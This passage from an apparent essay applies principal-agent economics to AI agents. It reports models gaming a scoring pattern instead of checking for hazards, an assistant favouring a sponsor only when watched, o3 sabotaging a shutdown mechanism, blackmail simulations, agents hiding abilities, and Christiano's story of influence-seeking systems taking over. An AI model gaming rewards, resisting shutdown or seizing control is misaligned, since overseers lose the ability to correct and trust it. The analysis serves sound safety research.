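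Fable 5's concern for the other player also seems to depend on the setting. In the original game it took the easy 0.35 most of the time, even at a query cost of 0.10. The scripted test displayed the payoffs and made the harm to the other player certain, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither test alone is a sound basis for predicting how Fable 5 would treat a colleague.

### Rewarding success without the check

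Malenfant also tried to improve play with GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its past attempts and scores, then rewrites its own instructions. Muse Spark 1.1's joint success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, and its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The most valuable option on every list was the unsafe one, so the model could succeed by always choosing the second most valuable. It learned this pattern from the scores of many games, without being told. This was an improvement by the game's own scoring, because players who use the pattern can also answer the easy question and earn 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 for players who query.

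The weakness appeared when Malenfant kept the new instructions but changed the pattern. When the unsafe option was unrelated to value, Muse's success rate fell to 12.5%, compared with 89% under its original instructions. When the unsafe option was always the least valuable one, the rate fell to zero, compared with 100% under the original instructions.

A reward for success encourages the easiest way to succeed. At first, success was good evidence that the models had checked for hazards, because they had no other reliable way to succeed. Once they knew the pattern, success was no longer evidence of checking. The switching rule also stopped applying, because a query no longer added 1.0 to the pair's payoff.

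The reward didn't determine which method a model would learn. Three runs with Opus 4.8 all reached 100% success, but one produced instructions to query every time and the other two relied on the pattern. Only the first kept working when the pattern changed, but a developer comparing those scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, trains on sets of games that look identical to the players but have different unsafe options, so players can't solve them all by following a visible pattern. It credits a query only if the result is better than in a replay without it. Muse then queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game.

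When the least valuable option was the unsafe one, only 7% of Muse's queries improved on what it would have achieved without them. A principal might accept the other queries as insurance against a change in the hazard, but it has to decide beforehand that it wants checks that usually find nothing.

### What promises and extra resources change

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) used a prompt that told a shopping assistant to act in the customer's best interests but also described it as deeply committed to Shell Oil's profits. The text about Shell stood in for the values that a developer instils in training. The customer wanted an electric car, and the options were a Tesla for $40,000 and a Porsche Cayenne for $50,000.

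GPT-4 chose the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5 behaved much like an employee who favours the boss only when the boss is watching. It chose the Porsche in 62% to 77% of trials when Shell would see its explanation, and in 0% to 9% when Shell would not.

Phelps and Ranson took this as a sign that models might respond to outside incentives, which they planned to test later. But GPT-3.5 had nothing to gain from Shell's approval. Mentioning Shell as a reader may simply have made a choice in Shell's favour a more fitting continuation of the prompt.

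Malenfant summarizes a later experiment by Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu (2025), in which language models played both sides of a hidden-action game. As principals, the models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust. When the models deliberated more, their behaviour came closer to the theoretical equilibrium. This may show only that they got better at solving the game. Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* that language models have economics textbooks in their training data.

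*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether a promised reward makes a model work better. The experiment used 60 tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Half of the 240 runs included a message saying that the model's bonus and "continued employment" depended on success. Separately, half of the runs used a small DeepSeek model with one attempt per task. The other half sent the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a larger thinking budget, and also included a check of every answer and a second try after a failure.

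| | No promise | Promise of a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one attempt | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| More resources | 100% | 100% |

The promise had no detectable effect. The extra resources helped only with the 15 calendar tasks, where success rose from 60% to 100% without the promise. The small model already solved nearly all the other tasks, which left little room for improvement and limits what the experiment can show about promises.

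Su presents the extra resources as an incentive, in contrast to mere words, but Su's definition requires an incentive to depend on verified results. In the experiment, the stronger model received tasks because they were valuable, before anyone had seen a result. The second try was available only after a failure, so nothing rewarded success. The experiment therefore shows that a better model with more time and feedback solves more calendar problems.

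The improvement also raised the average cost per task by a factor of 4.8, according to Su's calculation, which assumes that the stronger model costs four times as much per token. At that cost, a method that always succeeds gives more successes per dollar only if the cheaper method succeeds less than 1/4.8, or about 21%, of the time, but the cheaper method succeeded 90% of the time.

In a separate simulation, Su built agents that do raise their effort when offered more. Even with these agents, increasing the bonus by half made no statistically significant difference to the value obtained per unit of cost, whereas allowing them only to draft documents reduced that value by 75%.

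### Does the model want the payoff?

A worker on commission sells more because the worker wants the money, but a model may choose the option with the higher payoff simply because it was told to. Malenfant's scripted test instructed models to maximize their private payoff, so Sol and Nemotron may just have been complying. They did the arithmetic correctly and acted on it, but they might have maximized the pair's payoff just as precisely if the prompt had told them to.

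Su's message is a partial check because it promised a reward without making the reward the task. If bonuses motivated models, the promise should have increased their effort. It had no noticeable effect, which fits the view that models follow a stated goal but aren't motivated by a promised payment. However, the two experiments used different models and tasks, and the second had little room to detect an improvement.

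A budget of 3,000 tokens can improve a model's performance even if the model does not respond to tokens as a reward, just as better tools can help an employee who doesn't care about tools. To show that extra tokens work as an incentive, an experimenter would have to promise them for later tasks and see whether the model does better on the current one, which Su's experiment did not do.

A model with interests of its own should act on them without any stated payoff, and sometimes against instructions. The clearest candidates for such behavior are the blackmail simulations that Rauba and colleagues cited as evidence of scheming, since no one had offered those models anything for staying in operation.

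A principal could use such an interest to bargain with an agent, but doing so could be dangerous. Su proposes that long-lived agents earn trust, resources and permissions through good work, and lose what they have earned if the principal resets them. If this made an agent value its future enough to work harder, the agent would also have a reason to avoid being reset. The agent in the off-switch game accepted shutdown because it had no such stake in its future. Su acknowledges the risk that agents will resist resets and wants resets to stay easy.

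Hadfield and Koh advise against treating AI agents as equivalent to people, even when their choices look like those of a textbook agent. They cite several studies in which language models' choices were consistent with maximizing expected utility, and another that challenges the idea that models have stable preferences. Fable 5 behaved differently in the two versions of the warning game, which supports their caution.

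### Is training a contract?

Rewards also differ from contracts in how they change behaviour. A contract takes the agent's preferences as given and changes what each action earns, whereas training changes the model itself, making it more likely to produce whatever scored well.

If a firm stops paying a bonus for thorough repairs, a worker who dislikes effort goes back to shallow ones. A trained model receives no further reward after its release, yet it continues to act as training shaped it. However, a bonus still motivates the worker in an unfamiliar situation that the contract covers, because the worker still wants money, while a model behaves well in an unfamiliar situation only if what it learned carries over. A principal who delegates to a trained model therefore has to ask how well the training generalizes, instead of checking the incentive constraint as a contract designer would.

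Choosing agents' preferences could solve problems that contracts can't. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a developer trains each agent to weight the other's payoff one-fifth as much as its own. Working is then worth 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 to each agent, which equals the cost of working. With any greater weight, both agents strictly prefer to work. This is consistent with Holmström's theorem, which applies to agents who care only about their own share.

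The freedom to shape an AI agent's preferences can also do harm when principals use it against each other. Hadfield and Koh consider agents that bargain on behalf of people. Suppose two firms can split a gain of 100 by making a deal. If one trains its agent to refuse anything less than 70, and the other's agent accepts whatever is left, the first firm gets 70. If both train their agents to refuse anything less than 70, there is no deal and both get nothing. A firm could look for a stubborn human negotiator, but it can shape an AI agent's preferences far more freely.

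### How far do trained preferences carry over?

A developer chooses what to reward but doesn't directly choose the preferences that result. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. Paying a human programmer to write insecure code would not normally change the programmer's views on harming people.

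The same training can also lead to different preferences. Researchers at Anthropic first trained models on documents discussing the values the models were meant to have, then gave them the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models given the same examples could adopt different values depending on which documents they were trained on first, so an economist who knew only the rewards could not have predicted the difference.

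Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that carries over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in a test with fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting under pressure. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

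Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful because it improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. The models resembled the teachers whose pupils do well only on the measured part of the curriculum. But the teachers respond to a continuing reward, while these models had learned something too narrow and would keep acting on it without further reward.

Training would work much more like a contract if a model behaved as the developer wanted in order to protect its existing aims. The training reward would then work like a wage, and the good behaviour might stop when the training did. A model might behave this way if it already had stable aims and knew that its scores would determine how training changed it. Hadfield and Koh ask whether AI agents will allow people to alter their preferences, and mention a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism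 meant to shut it down.

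## What do the models say about agents more capable than their principals?

A principal can tolerate an agent with different aims as long as the principal understands the work well enough to reward, restrict or replace the agent. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people might gradually lose that ability. In one part of the story, people give AI systems goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones they care about, such as reducing reported crime instead of actual crime. For a while people notice the difference and correct the measure, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to keep up. In the other part, training may favour systems that seek influence, because performing well is a good way to gain it. These systems behave well until a crisis gives them a chance to take over.

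The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this would take far larger agency rents than economists have found. He expects losses from delegation to grow roughly in line with the value of the work, so if AI systems become twice as useful, people lose twice as much and still come out ahead. Economic models typically assume agents that reason perfectly, yet the rents in them are usually modest. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old king would be worse off with a smarter adviser. In his view, anyone who thinks AI agents are a special case should have to show why.

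Christiano replied that ordinary rents are enough to shift control from people to AI agents. Suppose the agents do work worth 100 a year and keep 10 as rent. People receive the other 90, compared with the 50 they could produce alone, and save 5. If the agents save all 10, they get two thirds of the new capital each year. People are richer than before, but their share of control keeps shrinking. The worst harm comes later, from what the agents do with their influence, and a model of rents doesn't cover that.

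Hanson considered this a much older worry about relative wealth, and he had read Christiano's essay as a story about agents failing their principals. The essay supports both readings. It says people will get richer for a while, but also describes investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact.

Christiano also changed the example of the king. In his version, a young king suffers when the king next door gets smarter advisers, because he then has to defer more to his own. Hanson asked for a model in which such rivals both end up worse off. In a simple one, a king who defers to a smart adviser takes 3 from a rival who doesn't defer, and loses 1 in rent and control. If neither king defers, both get 0. If only one does, he gets 2 and his rival gets −3. If both do, each gets −1. Each king does better by deferring whatever the other does, so both defer and end up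 worse off than if neither had, although neither adviser earns much.

Bargaining could create similar pressure, as with the two firms in the last section that trained their agents to refuse anything less than 70.

### Why doesn't competition remove the rent?

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson assessed the dispute after consulting Christiano, Hanson and several economists. They first wrote that economic theory confirms that agents will earn rents when interests differ and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, who also writes about AI risk, asked why many agents competing for a job wouldn't bid down the pay until nobody earned more than the work costs. Carlier and Davidson then changed their claim to say only that agents could earn rents, and added that real competition is never perfect.

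Limited liability provides a better answer. In the earlier example, the firm pays 20 for a success and nothing for a failure, which leaves the agent a rent of 12. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for 15 per success. The rival would make 0.9 × 15 − 6 = 7.5 by working and 0.6 × 15 = 9 by idling. The firm should expect the rival to idle, so it should reject the offer. More applicants wouldn't change this. Applicants could instead compete by paying up to 12 in advance for the job, but only if they have assets. If they do, the rent disappears without any improvement in monitoring.

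Carlier and Davidson also warn that results in this field depend heavily on a model's details, so the field has no general answer to how large AI agents' rents would be. The same example supports their warning, because an agent can be "more capable" in several ways. A success is again worth 100 to the firm.

| Agent | Rent if the firm pays for effort | Firm's best choice | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
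| Original | 12 | Pay for effort | 72 |
| Succeeds 80% of the time without effort, not 60% | 48 | Accept careless work and pay no rent | 80 |
| Succeeds 99% of the time with effort, not 90% | 9.2 | Pay for effort | 83.8 |
| Effort costs it 2, not 6 | 4 | Pay for effort | 84 |

The firm does better with each of the more capable agents, as Hanson would expect, and none of them gets a larger rent. But these calculations assume that the firm knows all the numbers and that the worst an idle agent can do is fail.

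### What if the principal overrates its own checks?

Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most work on limited rationality covers the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Hanson answered that the existing models with less rational principals don't show huge additional rents. Christiano argued that economists would normally represent a difference in intelligence as a difference in information, which does cause agency problems. Hanson replied that only certain information causes them, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and he saw no reason for smarter agents to have much more of it.

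Thorough work costs more when the agent is better at disguising poor work. In the billing example, a review caught half of all shallow patches, so a price of 40 was enough to get a thorough one. Suppose a more capable agent can get three-quarters of its shallow patches past the review. The firm would then have to pay 80 for a thorough patch. If it knew this, it would do better to offer 10 for a shallow patch, which would leave the firm with 30.

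A firm that doesn't know this continues to offer 40 for patches that survive review. The agent can make 10 from thorough work or 0.75 × 40 − 10 = 20 from shallow work, so it does shallow work. If rejected patches are worthless, the firm gets an average value of 30 and pays 30. It expected to keep 60 but only breaks even, although the agent's rent has risen only from 10 to 20. If the shallow patches also did hidden damage, the firm would have been better off not delegating. In a standard model, delegating can't leave the principal worse off on average, because the principal understands the deal well enough to refuse it.

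The agent's rent is therefore a poor measure of what the principal loses. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent spends its pay on a gun and later shoots the principal, its rent doesn't include the harm from the shooting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a broader measure, Michael Jensen and William Meckling's 1976 concept of "agency costs". These consist of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing its conduct, and the value lost because the agent still decides differently than the principal would. Even this measure leaves out harm to people outside the relationship.

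Agents more capable than their principals already exist for some kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks from METR, an independent evaluator. A principal can often score such work without being able to do it, much as a simple program can check a difficult proof.

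AI models still do worse where success is harder to define. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is partly reassuring, since models are furthest ahead where their work is easiest to check. But they are also improving at tasks that are hard to score, where a principal could more easily make the billing firm's mistake. Hanson also argued in 2019 that it was too early to work on the problem because nobody knew the details of these systems, but that argument no longer holds for coding agents.

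### Options the principal has never thought of

Most models of delegation assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Carlier and Davidson consider this assumption the models' main weakness for studying AI accidents. They cite an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. In a standard model, the principal would have foreseen the catalyst and ruled it out.

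Carlier and Davidson doubted that adding unawareness to the models would help, because the modeler has to choose the unforeseen action and how much harm it does, and the result then follows almost directly. Hanson replied that the conclusions of the supply and demand model also follow fairly directly from its assumptions, and it is still useful. He added that real principals are often unaware of something, so if leaving this out had made the models fail, economists would have had good reason to extend them. Carlier and Davidson accepted that catastrophic accidents would require unawareness on a much larger scale than in ordinary cases.

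Some models of unaware principals do have results that are hard to guess in advance. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, consider a principal who hasn't thought of some of the costs an agent might have. Suppose the firm that wanted an old program translated has never considered that a provider's cost could be as low as 4 per part. It offers 96 for 12 parts, which just covers the costs of a provider whose cost is 8 per part. A provider whose cost is 4 makes a profit of 48. If that provider mentioned that such a low cost was possible, the firm would switch to its best menu and the provider's profit would fall to 32, so the provider doesn't mention it.

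Now suppose the firm has thought only of the low cost, and offers 16 parts for 64. A provider with a cost of 8 has to tell the firm about that cost to get any work. The low-cost provider also gains by mentioning the higher cost, because the new menu pays it a rent of 32 instead of nothing. Francetich and Schipper show that with more than three possible costs, the cheaper providers may no longer want to mention the higher ones. But no provider ever tells the firm about lower costs that the firm hasn't thought of. A developer that hasn't imagined some ability in its model is in a similar position if the model gains by hiding that ability.

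In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) asks how to get an expert to reveal things the principal hasn't thought of. In an example that uses his payoffs, an investor chooses among funds A, B and C, and the broker earns the highest commission on C and none on A. The best fund for the investor depends on the exchange rate, but only the broker has thought of that. The rate is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable.

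| Plan | Investor gets | Broker gets |
|---|---|---|
| B whatever the rate | 3 | 2 |
| A if the rate is favourable, B if not | 5 | 1 |
| C if the rate is favourable, B if not | 4 | 3 |

Without advice, the investor always chooses B. The broker doesn't explain exchange rates, because the investor would then switch to the plan worth 5, which would leave the broker worse off. The investor can solve this by promising to stay with B unless the broker agrees to a change. The broker then explains exchange rates, the investor proposes the plan worth 4, and both gain.

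The broker can also profit by revealing information in stages. If the investor hasn't heard of fund B either, the investor buys A by default, which earns the broker nothing. The broker would earn 1 by explaining everything at once, but earns 3 by mentioning B first and exchange rates later.

Piermont proves that every method of getting the expert to reveal everything is equivalent to a series of proposals that the expert can veto. A principal who can't credibly promise the expert a veto therefore can't get the expert to reveal everything. As with screening, a developer would find it hard to make that promise credible to an AI model.

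In both of these models, the principal's losses are limited because the agent can hide an option but can't use it without the principal's approval. An agent with more freedom can do more harm. Francetich and Schipper mention work on delegation by Lei and Zhao (2021), in which principals who are unaware of more contingencies let the agent choose from a large set of projects, so those who understand least give away a lot of control. Carlier and Davidson were too pessimistic about what we could learn from such models, but they were right that no model can predict how harmful the unforeseen action will be.

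A principal can guard against unforeseen actions by listing what the agent may do instead of what it may not. This works only if the agent can't do anything not on the list, which the theory of delegation assumes. In the security tests described earlier, a configuration error gave Claude models internet access that their instructions said they didn't have. Even a permitted action can have consequences nobody foresaw, as with the catalyst.

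### Who enforces the agreement?

A critic of Hanson's argument pointed out that agents often betray their principals in politics, where no court can be relied on to stop them. In 1483, for example, Richard III took the English throne from his twelve-year-old nephew, Edward V, while serving as the boy's protector. Hanson replied that a few such cases don't show that smarter agents are worse on average. This is a fair reply, since advisers have overthrown adult rulers too. But the cases do show that a principal can lose a great deal when nobody enforces the agreement.

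Carlier and Davidson thought enforcement would probably work while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful systems did the enforcing. They also argued that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. To do that, people would have to notice the problem in time and give up a useful system while their competitors kept using it.

A commenter on their essay thought that enforcement was not the real difficulty. The commenter reasoned that people delegate to an AI system by setting its motivation, not by drafting a legal contract, and that the contract in a sense enforces itself because the system will want to preserve that motivation. This argument works if training produces the motivation the developer intended, but otherwise the system will preserve the wrong motivation.

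Agreements can also hold without a court when both sides gain from continuing. Suppose an agent earns a rent of 10 on every task, and after each task there is a 90% chance of another. Its expected future rent is 10 × 0.9/0.1 = 90, so it will keep to the agreement unless it can gain more than 90 by breaking it. An agent that could seize 900 would need a rent of 100 per task. Here greater capability does increase the rent the principal has to pay, because the agent can gain more by breaking the agreement.

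A crisis can end such an agreement suddenly. If the chance of another task falls to 50%, the expected future rent falls from 90 to 10, and an agent that has been reliable for years may become unreliable. This resembles the turning point in Christiano's story, when influence-seeking systems stop cooperating because their incentives have changed. Carlier and Davidson doubt that very powerful AI systems would gain much from continuing to deal with people, since they could have copies of themselves do the work.

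Su applies the same logic to personal AI agents that keep their memory and identity from task to task. In that model, if the principal verifies more of the agent's results or pays larger bonuses, the agent doesn't have to care as much about the future to keep working hard.

### What could an AI model earn?

Any rent (earnings beyond costs) from an AI model's work currently goes to a company. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) calculates the rent an agent would earn under the best contract for getting it to use the top-performing model in a dataset. This rent generally falls towards zero as the customer inspects results with larger sets of tests. The textbook result that better monitoring reduces rents therefore seems to hold for providers.

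An AI model itself has nothing to lose, so limited liability applies to it in the strictest form. But it can earn a rent only if it can receive something it values. Carlier and Davidson suggest computing time to use for its own purposes, but note that a system switched off after each task could not save any. Hanson thinks most of the wealth AI systems generate could go to their owners, just as most of what slaves earned above subsistence went to slave owners.

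According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, incentive pay has no effect on AI agents, so principals should adjust the agents' permissions instead. Broader permissions reduce monitoring costs but allow more actions that can go wrong. Su thinks permissions can themselves serve as a reward if the principal can set them and the agent can observe them, if they depend on verified results, and if they affect what the agent can do or gain. By Su's account, today's personal agents receive no such reward, because their performance changes neither the permissions users set nor the subscriptions users buy.

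Even if they met Su's conditions, each substitute for money would have a drawback that wages don't.

| Possible pay | When it would be a rent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | The model can spend some of it on its own aims | The principal has to find out what those aims are |
| Permissions | The model values what they let it do | They increase the damage it can do |
| Continued operation | The model prefers running to being stopped | It has a reason to resist shutdown |

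Permissions are an especially awkward way to reward an agent. In Su's model, the risk of an incident grows with the square of the agent's level of authority, so moving an agent from level 2 to level 4 quadruples the risk. Permissions can also undermine the agreement they are meant to support, by increasing what the agent can gain from breaking it. If each task has a 90% chance of being followed by another, permissions worth an extra 10 per task to the agent add 90 to its expected future rent. But if they also let it seize an extra 100 by betraying the principal, they make betrayal more attractive.
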